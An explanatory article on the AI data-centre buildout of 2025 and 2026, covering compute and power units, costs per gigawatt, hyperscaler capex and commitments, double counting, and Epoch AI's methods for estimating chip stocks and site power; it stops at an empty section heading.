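# The AI data-centre buildout of 2025 and 2026, and forecasts of the compute needed by 2030

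## What is being built, and how compute, power and money are counted

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that make and run artificial-intelligence systems. Companies have used data centres for decades to host websites, store files and run business software. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, demand for specialised AI chips jumped, and the largest technology companies began building data centres around them. Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates chip stocks and data-centre capacity from public evidence. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026.

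Forecasts for 2030 range from a modest expansion to many times today's investment. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future, and partly because they use the same terms, mainly "gigawatt", "spending" and "needed", to mean different things.

### Inside a data centre

AI data centres use chips called accelerators, which perform many calculations at once. Nvidia sells most of them and calls them GPUs. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium. Engineers install the chips in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. One Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

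Air cannot carry that much heat away, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers outside then release the heat. A site also needs a substation, emergency diesel generators and, increasingly, on-site gas turbines. It needs few people once it is running. The average site in Virginia has about 50 employees, compared with a peak of 1,500 workers during construction, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). The large American projects in the pipeline average 62 megawatts (MW). The biggest exceed 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), enough to power around a million American homes.

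These machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the developer makes a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Developers measure and price inference in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Inference can bring in money as it runs, while training earns nothing until the model goes on sale.

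Whether training and inference belong in different places depends partly on how quickly users need a response. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, argues in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that training can go wherever power is cheap, but inference should be near its users so that responses are fast. Distance matters little for chatbots and most software agents, though, because a signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, by Epoch AI's arithmetic, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. It could matter a good deal for self-driving cars or video games.

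### Who owns the machines and who uses them

The largest buyers of accelerators are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest cloud and data-centre businesses: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. The developers of the most capable models, or frontier labs, often rent computing capacity from them. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind uses its parent's machines. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, OpenAI and Anthropic rent partly because they have no public credit rating, so lenders would not finance a giant campus backed only by their promise to pay, but will finance one backed by a hyperscaler.

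The hyperscaler may itself be a tenant, because property developers and infrastructure funds put up many of the buildings and lease them out. A site's landlord, chip owner and user can therefore be three separate companies, which makes double counting easy. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, so adding Google's compute to Anthropic's counts some chips twice.

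### Units of compute and power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia rates its H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024, at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic common in training. At that rating, 100,000 H100s would finish a run the size of Grok 4's in 29 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

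Since chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is simple:

H100e = number of chips × FLOP per second of each chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

This measure compares theoretical peak speeds. It leaves out memory and networking, and inference often uses even lower precision, so the measure is better suited to training than to serving customers.

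Electrical power is the other common measure, because companies disclose it more readily than chip counts and because cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. Power figures vary greatly depending on what they include. An Nvidia GB200-generation chip draws about 1,200 watts by itself. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.53 to account for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for switches and other computing equipment outside it, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The site's peak draw per chip is therefore about 2,900 watts, of which the chip itself uses about 40 per cent.

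IT power, the total after the second multiplication, covers all the computing equipment. Facility power, the total after the third, covers the whole site. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, which run efficient sites, and 1.4 for others. A gigawatt of IT power supports about 478,000 of these chips, while a gigawatt of facility power supports about 399,000 at a hyperscaler and 342,000 elsewhere. IT power and facility power both describe capacity, the most a site can draw, and average consumption is lower.

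### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI has disclosed that it used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 1.9 GW to 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI's conversion assumes that OpenAI meant IT power, which Epoch AI considers 90 per cent likely. It also assumes that OpenAI, which rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, added chips each year in the same proportions as Nvidia's sales about one quarter earlier, to allow time for installation. An H100 takes 1,453 watts of IT power and counts as one H100e, while a GB200-generation chip takes 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53. One megawatt therefore supports 688 H100e of the older chip or about 1,210 of the newer one. So 1.9 GW could represent from 1.3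 million H100e, if every chip were an H100, to 2.3 million, if every chip were of the newer type.

Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by going rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e. This gives some support to the earlier estimate because the two methods share few assumptions, though both depend on figures that OpenAI or the press supplied.

Each generation of chips does more computation per watt, so compute grows faster than power. OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts rose 9.5-fold in those two years while its compute, on the same estimates, rose about 17-fold. The difference can be larger at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google campus in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. Power there would rise by two-thirds and compute about 4.5-fold. Forecasts of the same buildout can therefore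 show very different growth rates depending on whether they are in gigawatts or H100e.

### What one gigawatt costs

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings and servers. Van Nieuwerburgh adds it up for a 200 MW campus. The building costs $11 million per MW, or $2.2 billion. Substations and grid connections add $0.4 billion. For the computing equipment, he assumes that AI servers fill 70 per cent of the capacity at $40 million per MW, which adds $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per GW. If AI servers filled the whole campus, the total would be $53 billion per GW at the same prices.

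*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), from Goldman Sachs, estimates the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre by starting with the chips. It assumes that each chip, including its share of the server, costs $80,500 and draws 3,000 watts, and that the PUE is 1.2. One gigawatt of facility power then leaves 833 MW for computers, enough for about 278,000 chips costing $22.4 billion. The building adds $15 billion, at $15 million per MW, and new power supply adds $2.5 billion, at $2,500 per kilowatt. The total is about $40 billion.

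Now take one gigawatt of IT power instead. The site has to be 1.2 GW in all, each item grows by a fifth, and the answer is $48 billion. The prices and the technology are the same in both sums, and the $8 billion difference comes entirely from the definition. (Both apply the building price to facility megawatts. Applied to IT megawatts, it would bring the totals down to about $37 billion and $45 billion.)

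A change of definition can look like a fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a typical cost of $44 billion per GW of server power. The institute's current figure is $38 billion per GW of IT power, which also includes the switches and other equipment outside the servers. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14, Epoch AI's factor for converting server power to IT power, gives $38.6 billion, so the change of definition accounts for almost all of the difference.

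The brokerage Bernstein reached a similar figure in October 2026 by pricing the parts of each rack. Its estimates range from $34.6 billion per GW for a site with OpenAI's own chip to $39.5 billion for one with Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, according to *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026) on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). The range is narrow even though the systems differ widely in price. A Google TPU system costs less than 40 per cent as much as a Vera Rubin rack, but it draws so much less power that a gigawatt can power nearly three times as many. The cost per gigawatt is therefore a poor guide to how much computing the money buys.

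| Estimate | Per GW of facility power | Per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Greenbaum | $40bn | $48bn |
| Epoch AI | about $30bn | $38bn |
| Bernstein, Vera Rubin, in 东方财富网 | $39.5bn | about $45bn |

The last figure in the table is Bernstein's total multiplied by its assumed PUE of 1.15. Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion probably belongs in the right-hand column, since he compares 200 MW to two thousand racks, which would draw about 100 kW each.

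Lee and Greenbaum put the machines at $27 billion per GW of IT power, and Epoch AI puts them at $26 billion. Their estimates for buildings and power supply differ more, at $21 billion and $12 billion respectively. Prices also change quickly. In June, Bernstein put a Vera Rubin site at about $47 billion per GW, as 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, but it cut the figure four months later, largely because it lowered its assumptions about memory. A reasonable working number is $40 billion per GW, with an error of perhaps a quarter either way before anyone specifies what the gigawatt measures.

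Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* points out that the official US series on data-centre construction covers only the physical structures. The series therefore excludes the machines inside them, which make up about two-thirds of the cost in the estimates above.

### Money terms

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years its owner expects to use it. A $50,000 accelerator that lasts five years produces a charge of $10,000 a year. Lee and Greenbaum give typical lives of four to six years for AI chips, about 20 for buildings and 25 or more for power plant. On Bernstein's figures, depreciation for a Vera Rubin site would be about $6.6 billion per GW a year if everything in it lasted six years. Electricity would cost $1.3 billion per GW a year at a fairly high price.

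The assumed life of the computing equipment affects the estimated cost more than almost any other input. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running 1 GW of IT capacity costs $8.5 billion a year, including a return to investors. The estimate rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Nobody yet knows how long the chips now being installed will last.

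A commitment is a signed promise to buy or lease in future, which becomes spending only later and sometimes never in full. The supplier counts the same promise as backlog, meaning contracted revenue for goods or services it has yet to deliver, so one contract can appear as a commitment in a lab's accounts and as backlog in a cloud company's. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its cash capex. Leasing a data centre can protect a company's free cash flow for a time, because someone else pays for the construction.

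Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana combines several of these devices. Meta sold 80 per cent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own and finance the one project, borrowed $27 billion. Meta will rent the site from 2029 on four-year leases that it can decline to renew. If it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. This guarantee resembles a backstop, a stronger company's promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if a weaker customer stops paying. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that under current American accounting rules, neither the future rent nor the guarantee yet appears on Meta's balance sheet. Capex alone therefore understates what hyperscalers have committed to. He cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that they have about $970 billion of lease commitments,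 $660 billion of it off their balance sheets.

### Three meanings of "needed"

In forecasts, the compute "needed" by 2030 can mean at least three things. One is the compute required to serve paying customers, which forecasters estimate from how many people and firms will use AI, how many tokens they will consume and how much computing each token requires. This estimate depends heavily on price. If demand is elastic, cheaper compute increases use so much that total spending does not fall.

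A second question is how much compute it would take to keep model training growing at its past rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates from the largest machines to date and projects that the leading system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power. Those figures are for one machine, whereas an estimate of customer demand covers a worldwide fleet. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs have taken up most of the world's supply, capex would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold annually, rising from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. It doubts that this growth can last without a dramatic acceleration of the economy.

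The third question, from economic theory, is how much society should invest in compute, given what AI might add to future output. In economic models of this question, the optimal investment is the amount at which another dollar of compute yields just enough future benefit to justify its cost. That amount can be far more than customers will pay for in 2030 if the benefits arrive later or go to people who never buy the service.

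If researchers halved the compute needed for each answer, serving a fixed number of customers would take half as much compute, unless cheaper answers led to more use. A projection based on past growth in training compute would not change. The economically optimal amount of compute might even rise, because each chip would produce more value.

Many widely quoted totals measure none of the three. Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales. Their total of $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031 is the cost of the chips those forecasts imply, plus the data centres and power supply needed to run them. They do not try to predict how much AI anyone will use.

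## What company accounts show about spending and commitments

US public companies report their spending every quarter, and most also give guidance, their own forecast for the year. Auditors check the annual figures, and regulators can punish a company that misstates them, so these are the most reliable figures for money already spent on the buildout. Guidance is less reliable because companies revise it, and commitments are even less reliable because each company decides, within broad rules, what to count.

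### Capex at the four largest spenders

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft account for most of the spending. The table shows what they spent from July to September, along with their guidance for 2026 after three rounds of results, which the blogger and investor Fitzgerald (2026) compiled in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| $ billion | January guidance | July guidance | October guidance | Spent in third quarter |
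|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210.2 |

The four spent about $250 billion in 2024 and about $415 billion in 2025, a rise of about two-thirds. The October guidance implies a further rise of about three-quarters in 2026. The 2024 figure follows from Fitzgerald's remark that spending in the latest quarter equalled 84 per cent of that year's total. The 2025 figure comes from earlier editions of the same scoreboard. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) put the third quarter of 2025 at $114 billion, up 18 per cent from the second, and a later edition put the first quarter of 2026 at $133 billion, up 4 per cent on the previous quarter and 72 per cent on the year. These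 figures imply spending of roughly $77 billion, $97 billion, $114 billion and $128 billion in the four quarters of 2025.

Most of these figures match the companies' own. Alphabet's quarterly filing gives capex of $51.4 billion for the quarter and $132.0 billion for nine months. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave the $45.2 billion and $170 billion figures on the October results call, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

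Amazon's guidance is harder to compare with Fitzgerald's quarterly figures, because the guidance covers only cash capex while his figures also include finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat as purchases. His growth rates imply that Amazon spent about $179 billion in the first nine months. Subtracting that from the $220 billion guidance would leave only $41 billion for the last quarter, little more than half of what it spent in the third. Amazon has not suggested that its spending will fall so sharply, so its total including leases will probably exceed $220 billion.

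In April Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion in 2026. In July it lowered the figure to $175 billion because of an accounting change, although its plans stayed the same. It now assumes that its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. Microsoft includes finance leases in capex, and a lease generally counts as a finance lease if it runs for most of the building's useful life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 per cent of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as ordinary rent, outside capex. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), on the July results, points out that the $15 billion moves to another part of the accounts. Microsoft cut the figure by a further $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. On Microsoft's old definition, the October total for the four companies would be about $735–755 billion.

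The four companies have not given totals for their 2027 capital spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft forecast growth for its financial year to June 2027, and Meta said in July that it was trying to maximise its capacity in both 2026 and 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about 37 per cent more than in 2026. That would be half the 2026 growth rate, but their combined free cash flow has already fallen 70 per cent in a year.

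### Oracle, SpaceX and the Chinese companies

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, tracks a wider group that adds Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October it forecast that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106 per cent, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In August, TrendForce's memory-research service DRAMeXchange reported that the firm expected the four Chinese companies' combined capex to grow by more than 80 per cent in 2026, with the largest increase at ByteDance.

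Subtracting the four American companies' guidance from the nine-company total of $957 billion leaves $217–237 billion for Oracle and the Chinese companies. That remainder is probably too large. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), from May, put capital spending by Amazon's cloud business above $230 billion, when Amazon's guidance for the whole company was about $200 billion. The nine-company total is an outside forecast and may include more spending than some companies have announced.

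Oracle's capex also understates the size of its cloud business. Oracle often installs its machines in buildings that other companies own, which has let it expand with less capex than its larger rivals, as S&P Global (2025) noted. The landlord pays for the building, and Oracle's share of the cost appears over time as rent.

TrendForce's nine companies do not include SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which merged with xAI in February 2026 and now owns xAI's data centres. SpaceX also supplies its competitors. When an analyst on Alphabet's July results call asked about renting capacity from outside companies such as SpaceX, managers described it as an expensive short-term way to serve large customers, according to the summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Alphabet warned that this rented capacity would reduce its profit margins in the third quarter, S&P Global (2026) reported.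 Such rent is an operating cost, so a chip that SpaceX owns and Google uses is not counted in Google's capex or in TrendForce's total.

### How much of the growth is higher prices

Part of the increase pays for higher prices rather than more equipment. Microsoft's managers said in April that higher component prices accounted for $25 billion of the $190 billion they then expected to spend in 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and TrendForce uses the same figure. That is 13 per cent of the total, but roughly a third of the planned $72 billion increase from 2025, when Microsoft spent about $118 billion, including finance leases.

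Amazon raised its guidance by $20 billion in July and blamed the cost of memory chips (Fortune, 2026). Alphabet attributed its own July increase mainly to faster delivery of capacity.

Together, Microsoft's $25 billion and Amazon's $20 billion come to about a seventh of the $315 billion by which the four companies' capex is set to rise in 2026. This share is a minimum because Alphabet and Meta have not quantified the effect of prices, and Amazon's January guidance may already have allowed for some inflation.

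TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) implies a much larger effect. It estimates that contract prices for server memory rose 64 per cent in the second half of 2025 and will rise about another 270 per cent in 2026. It forecasts that memory and storage chips will take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. If prices in 2026 average twice their level at the end of 2025, half of the year's memory bill would be due to inflation. For the four American companies, that would be about $170 billion, more than half of the year's increase in capex.

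But the 47 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with what the companies report. Alphabet said that servers and networking equipment made up about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. If memory alone took 47 per cent of that spending, less than a third of the equipment budget would remain for processors, networking and all other equipment. TrendForce's share for 2027 would exceed Alphabet's current share for all equipment. Memory prices have clearly risen a great deal, and their effect is probably more than a seventh but less than half.

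### Commitments

Purchase commitments normally stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. In *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, the newsletter writer Sean (2026) compared what the companies disclosed in their filings for 30 September 2026.

| | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet begun | How the company counts purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4bn | $130.5bn | Includes open orders; uses the contractual maximum where price or volume can vary |
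| Meta | $454.5bn | $355.7bn | Only contracts it cannot cancel; uses the minimum where terms vary |
| Amazon | $159.6bn for property and equipment, $94.8bn for energy, content and software | $164.9bn | Leaves out most cancellable orders; uses the minimum where terms vary |
| Microsoft | No total published | Not compared | – |

Alphabet's total is more than three and a half times Amazon's, even though Amazon has higher capex. Much of the gap must come from how the two companies count. When a contract lets the company vary how much it buys, Alphabet counts the maximum and Amazon counts the minimum. About $122 billion of Alphabet's total is mainly open purchase orders, which Amazon largely excludes.

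Some of this money has little to do with AI chips. Alphabet's total includes content licences and energy contracts that run as late as 2054. Its managers also cite $152 billion of "pre-commencement leases and other obligations", which is the $130.5 billion of leases in the table plus about $21 billion of other items. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the filing that Alphabet's backstops and similar promises, which cover other firms' data centres and power equipment, come to a further $98.5 billion.

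Payment dates are more useful than the totals. Alphabet must pay $213 billion of its commitments within 12 months, slightly more than its expected capex for all of 2026. This supports its statement that capex will rise significantly in 2027, though part of the money will go on energy, content and components for chips that it sells to others. Meta must pay $46 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and $121 billion in 2027. Amazon's contracts for property and equipment require only $64 billion in 2027, less than a third of its 2026 capex. Amazon leaves out most orders that it could cancel, so the low figure shows how much freedom it has to cut back but is a poor guide to what it plans to spend.

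Commitments are also growing quickly. Alphabet's stood at $811 billion at the end of June, according to Chang (2026), in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*. They rose by about $113 billion in three months, more than twice the company's capex of $51 billion in the same period.

In late October 2026, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web. Although the figures in the table follow different rules, those for three of the five companies add up to about $2.3 trillion, so a total of that size is plausible. Bloomberg's total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI, so it is not comparable with a year's capex. Spread evenly over ten years, $3 trillion would be $300 billion a year,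 well under half of what the four largest spenders will spend in 2026.

### What the labs have pledged

OpenAI's pledges are larger relative to its size than those of any hyperscaler, and they have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. By November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was citing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

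The $600 billion figure is less than half the earlier $1.4 trillion, but the two cover different periods. The larger figure works out at $175 billion a year and the smaller, if it covers 2026 to 2030, at $120 billion. The original Stargate plan was for $125 billion a year, but that was to be an investment in buildings and machines, with much of the money coming from partners, while the $600 billion is what OpenAI expects to spend on compute, most of which it rents. Even the lowest of the three annual rates is more than seven times OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion.

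Anthropic's announcements have been smaller. In November 2025 it said it would invest $50 billion in American data centres with the specialist developer Fluidstack. That month it also agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. It also uses a large site in Indiana that Amazon built mostly around its own Trainium chips.

A hyperscaler such as Alphabet could pay a large part of its commitments from the profits of its existing businesses, but the AI labs OpenAI and Anthropic can keep their largest promises only if their revenue continues to grow very quickly or investors continue to supply money.

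### How one dollar appears several times

Suppose a lab signs a contract to pay a cloud company $1 for compute. The lab announces a $1 commitment, and the cloud company adds $1 to its backlog. To serve the lab, the cloud company orders 60 cents' worth of servers, which it reports as a purchase commitment. The chip maker records 60 cents of orders, then promises 20 cents to the factories that will make the processors and memory.

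Someone who added up all of these announcements would get $3.40:

$1.00 + $1.00 + $0.60 + $0.60 + $0.20 = $3.40

The lab will pay only one dollar, and only 60 cents' worth of equipment will exist. (The 60 and 20 cents are illustrative.) When the servers arrive, the 60 cents moves from the cloud company's commitments to its capex, so anyone who adds this year's capex to last year's commitments counts it again. If the cloud company rents the machines from a third company, as Alphabet has done, the extra contract raises the total further.

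The hyperscalers' backlogs show how large the overlap could be. Microsoft's commercial backlog of contracted revenue was $677 billion at the end of September, up 73 per cent in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Alphabet's backlog was $568 billion. Amazon's was $496 billion in July, two and a half times its level a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*. The three backlogs total about $1.7 trillion, and a good part of that is the labs' pledges as recorded by the sellers. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI alone made up about 45 per cent of its commercial backlog.

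Hyperscalers also buy from one another, and sometimes sell to companies they partly own. Meta's purchase commitments include large contracts for other companies' cloud services, so one company's commitment can be part of another's backlog even when no AI lab is involved. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

Suppliers can also invest in their customers and get the money back as revenue. When Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic can use that money to pay Microsoft, which uses some of it to buy Nvidia's chips. The chips and the computing they do are real, but the part of Anthropic's spending funded this way is not independent evidence that its customers want more AI.

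Counting only what the final owner pays for buildings and equipment avoids double counting. Capex comes close to this for companies that own their data centres, but it misses sites that belong to landlords and project companies. Meta, for example, is paying only a fifth of the expected $41 billion combined cost of its Hyperion campus and another in Texas, according to Fitzgerald. The remaining $33 billion or so will therefore appear in other investors' accounts.

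### The buildout as a share of the economy

Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing reached 1.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent earlier. The four largest spenders' capex that quarter was $133 billion, about 1.7 per cent of GDP. The two percentages measure different things, because the companies' capex includes data centres abroad and Amazon's warehouses, while a national measure also covers computers that smaller businesses buy. The four companies' capex had grown by more than half by the third quarter, so the national share has probably risen further.

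Investment worth 1.4 per cent of GDP adds less than that to GDP when some of the equipment is imported. When an American company installs a server made in Taiwan, statisticians count the server as investment and then subtract it as an import. The net effect on that quarter's GDP is close to zero, apart from installation work and any profit American firms make on the sale.

The accounts also don't separate AI from other spending. Amazon said that its first guidance of $200 billion covered robotics and satellites as well as AI and chips, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Its cloud business took about 88 per cent of the company's capex in the second quarter, so warehouses were not the main cause of the increase, but cloud customers also run websites and databases. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its capex in the third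 quarter on short-lived assets, mainly processors. These included CPUs as well as GPUs, and Microsoft says that customers increasingly build products that need both. Alphabet attributes the "vast majority" of its capex to technical infrastructure that supports its AI work, but doesn't give a percentage. The growth since 2023 is mostly AI, but outsiders cannot calculate the exact share from the accounts.

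It is also hard to tell how much of the equipment is running. At the end of September, Alphabet had $145 billion of assets still under construction or assembly, mostly technical infrastructure. That was more than its capex for the first nine months of the year. These assets were not yet serving customers or reducing profits through depreciation, which starts only when an asset is ready for use. Once a server is ready, its depreciation is the same whether its chips are busy or idle.

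## What chip sales, satellite images and permits show has been built

Company accounts show the cost of equipment but seldom how many chips a company has, where they are or whether they are running. Epoch AI investigates these questions in two ways. It estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, which gives a world total without locations. It also examines satellite images and permits for individual sites, which gives locations but covers only part of the world.

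### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue the company reports each quarter for computing hardware. It leaves out networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, using executives' remarks to investors about how each model is selling, and then divides each model's revenue by its average price.

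In the quarter to January 2025, Nvidia had $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation of chips that followed the H100. Epoch AI estimates that these chips sold for $33,000 to $42,000 each, which implies sales of 262,000 to 333,000 chips. At 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e) per chip, that is 0.66 to 0.84 million H100e.

The chip price is the least certain input to Epoch AI's method. Analysts and journalists report different prices, and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of the revenue pays for other components. The method's results can be checked against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding China. The method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is about 2 per cent below Huang's, but it undercounts the faster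 Blackwell chips, so its estimate of total compute is about 7 per cent lower than his figures imply.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other companies' chips. Google buys its TPUs from the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google and divides that by a chip price calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's chips, it relies mainly on one disclosure by the company about Trainium2, along with known sites and analysts' estimates. For Huawei's, it has only analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium.

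### The installed stock

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled during the year. Not all of these chips were running. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware, and Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before any data centre has them. If chips start running three months after they are sold, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, or 12 million if the delay is six months. Both figures are based on cumulative sales, so they include any chips that have since failed or gone out of use.

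Sales have continued to grow in 2026. Epoch AI found in October that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, quarterly sales grew about sixfold.

The gap between 16 million and 20 million implies sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the next three quarters would have added about 5, 6 and 8 million, for a total of nearly 40 million by the end of September 2026. With the same delays of three to six months, a rough estimate is that 31 to 39 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026.

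That extrapolation could be too high. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, though these could be due to chance, and Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July. On the other hand, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Since H100e leaves out memory and networking, Epoch AI has also built an index of inference performance that includes both. By that measure, the world's capacity to run software agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute.

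### Estimating a site's power from above

Epoch AI learns of sites from news reports, company announcements and permits, then looks for them in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation.

The cooling units are the best visible guide to power, because nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a formula that predicts a unit's capacity from what a satellite can see, such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

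IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove.

At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and used its formula to estimate their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to 211.7 MW using standard conversion factors. Epoch AI has tuned its formula against known cases, so this close match is not a fully independent test. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

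Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are even harder to assess because they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside.

Permits provide information about parts of a site that are not yet visible in satellite images. American developers normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators or gas turbines. The application often lists the number and size of the machines and sometimes includes blueprints. But generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to a site's power, because some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup capacity than their peak demand.

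When a data centre's owner has not disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers them from purchases about a quarter earlier so that it can estimate compute from power. It used this method for OpenAI.

### How much of the world the tracked sites cover

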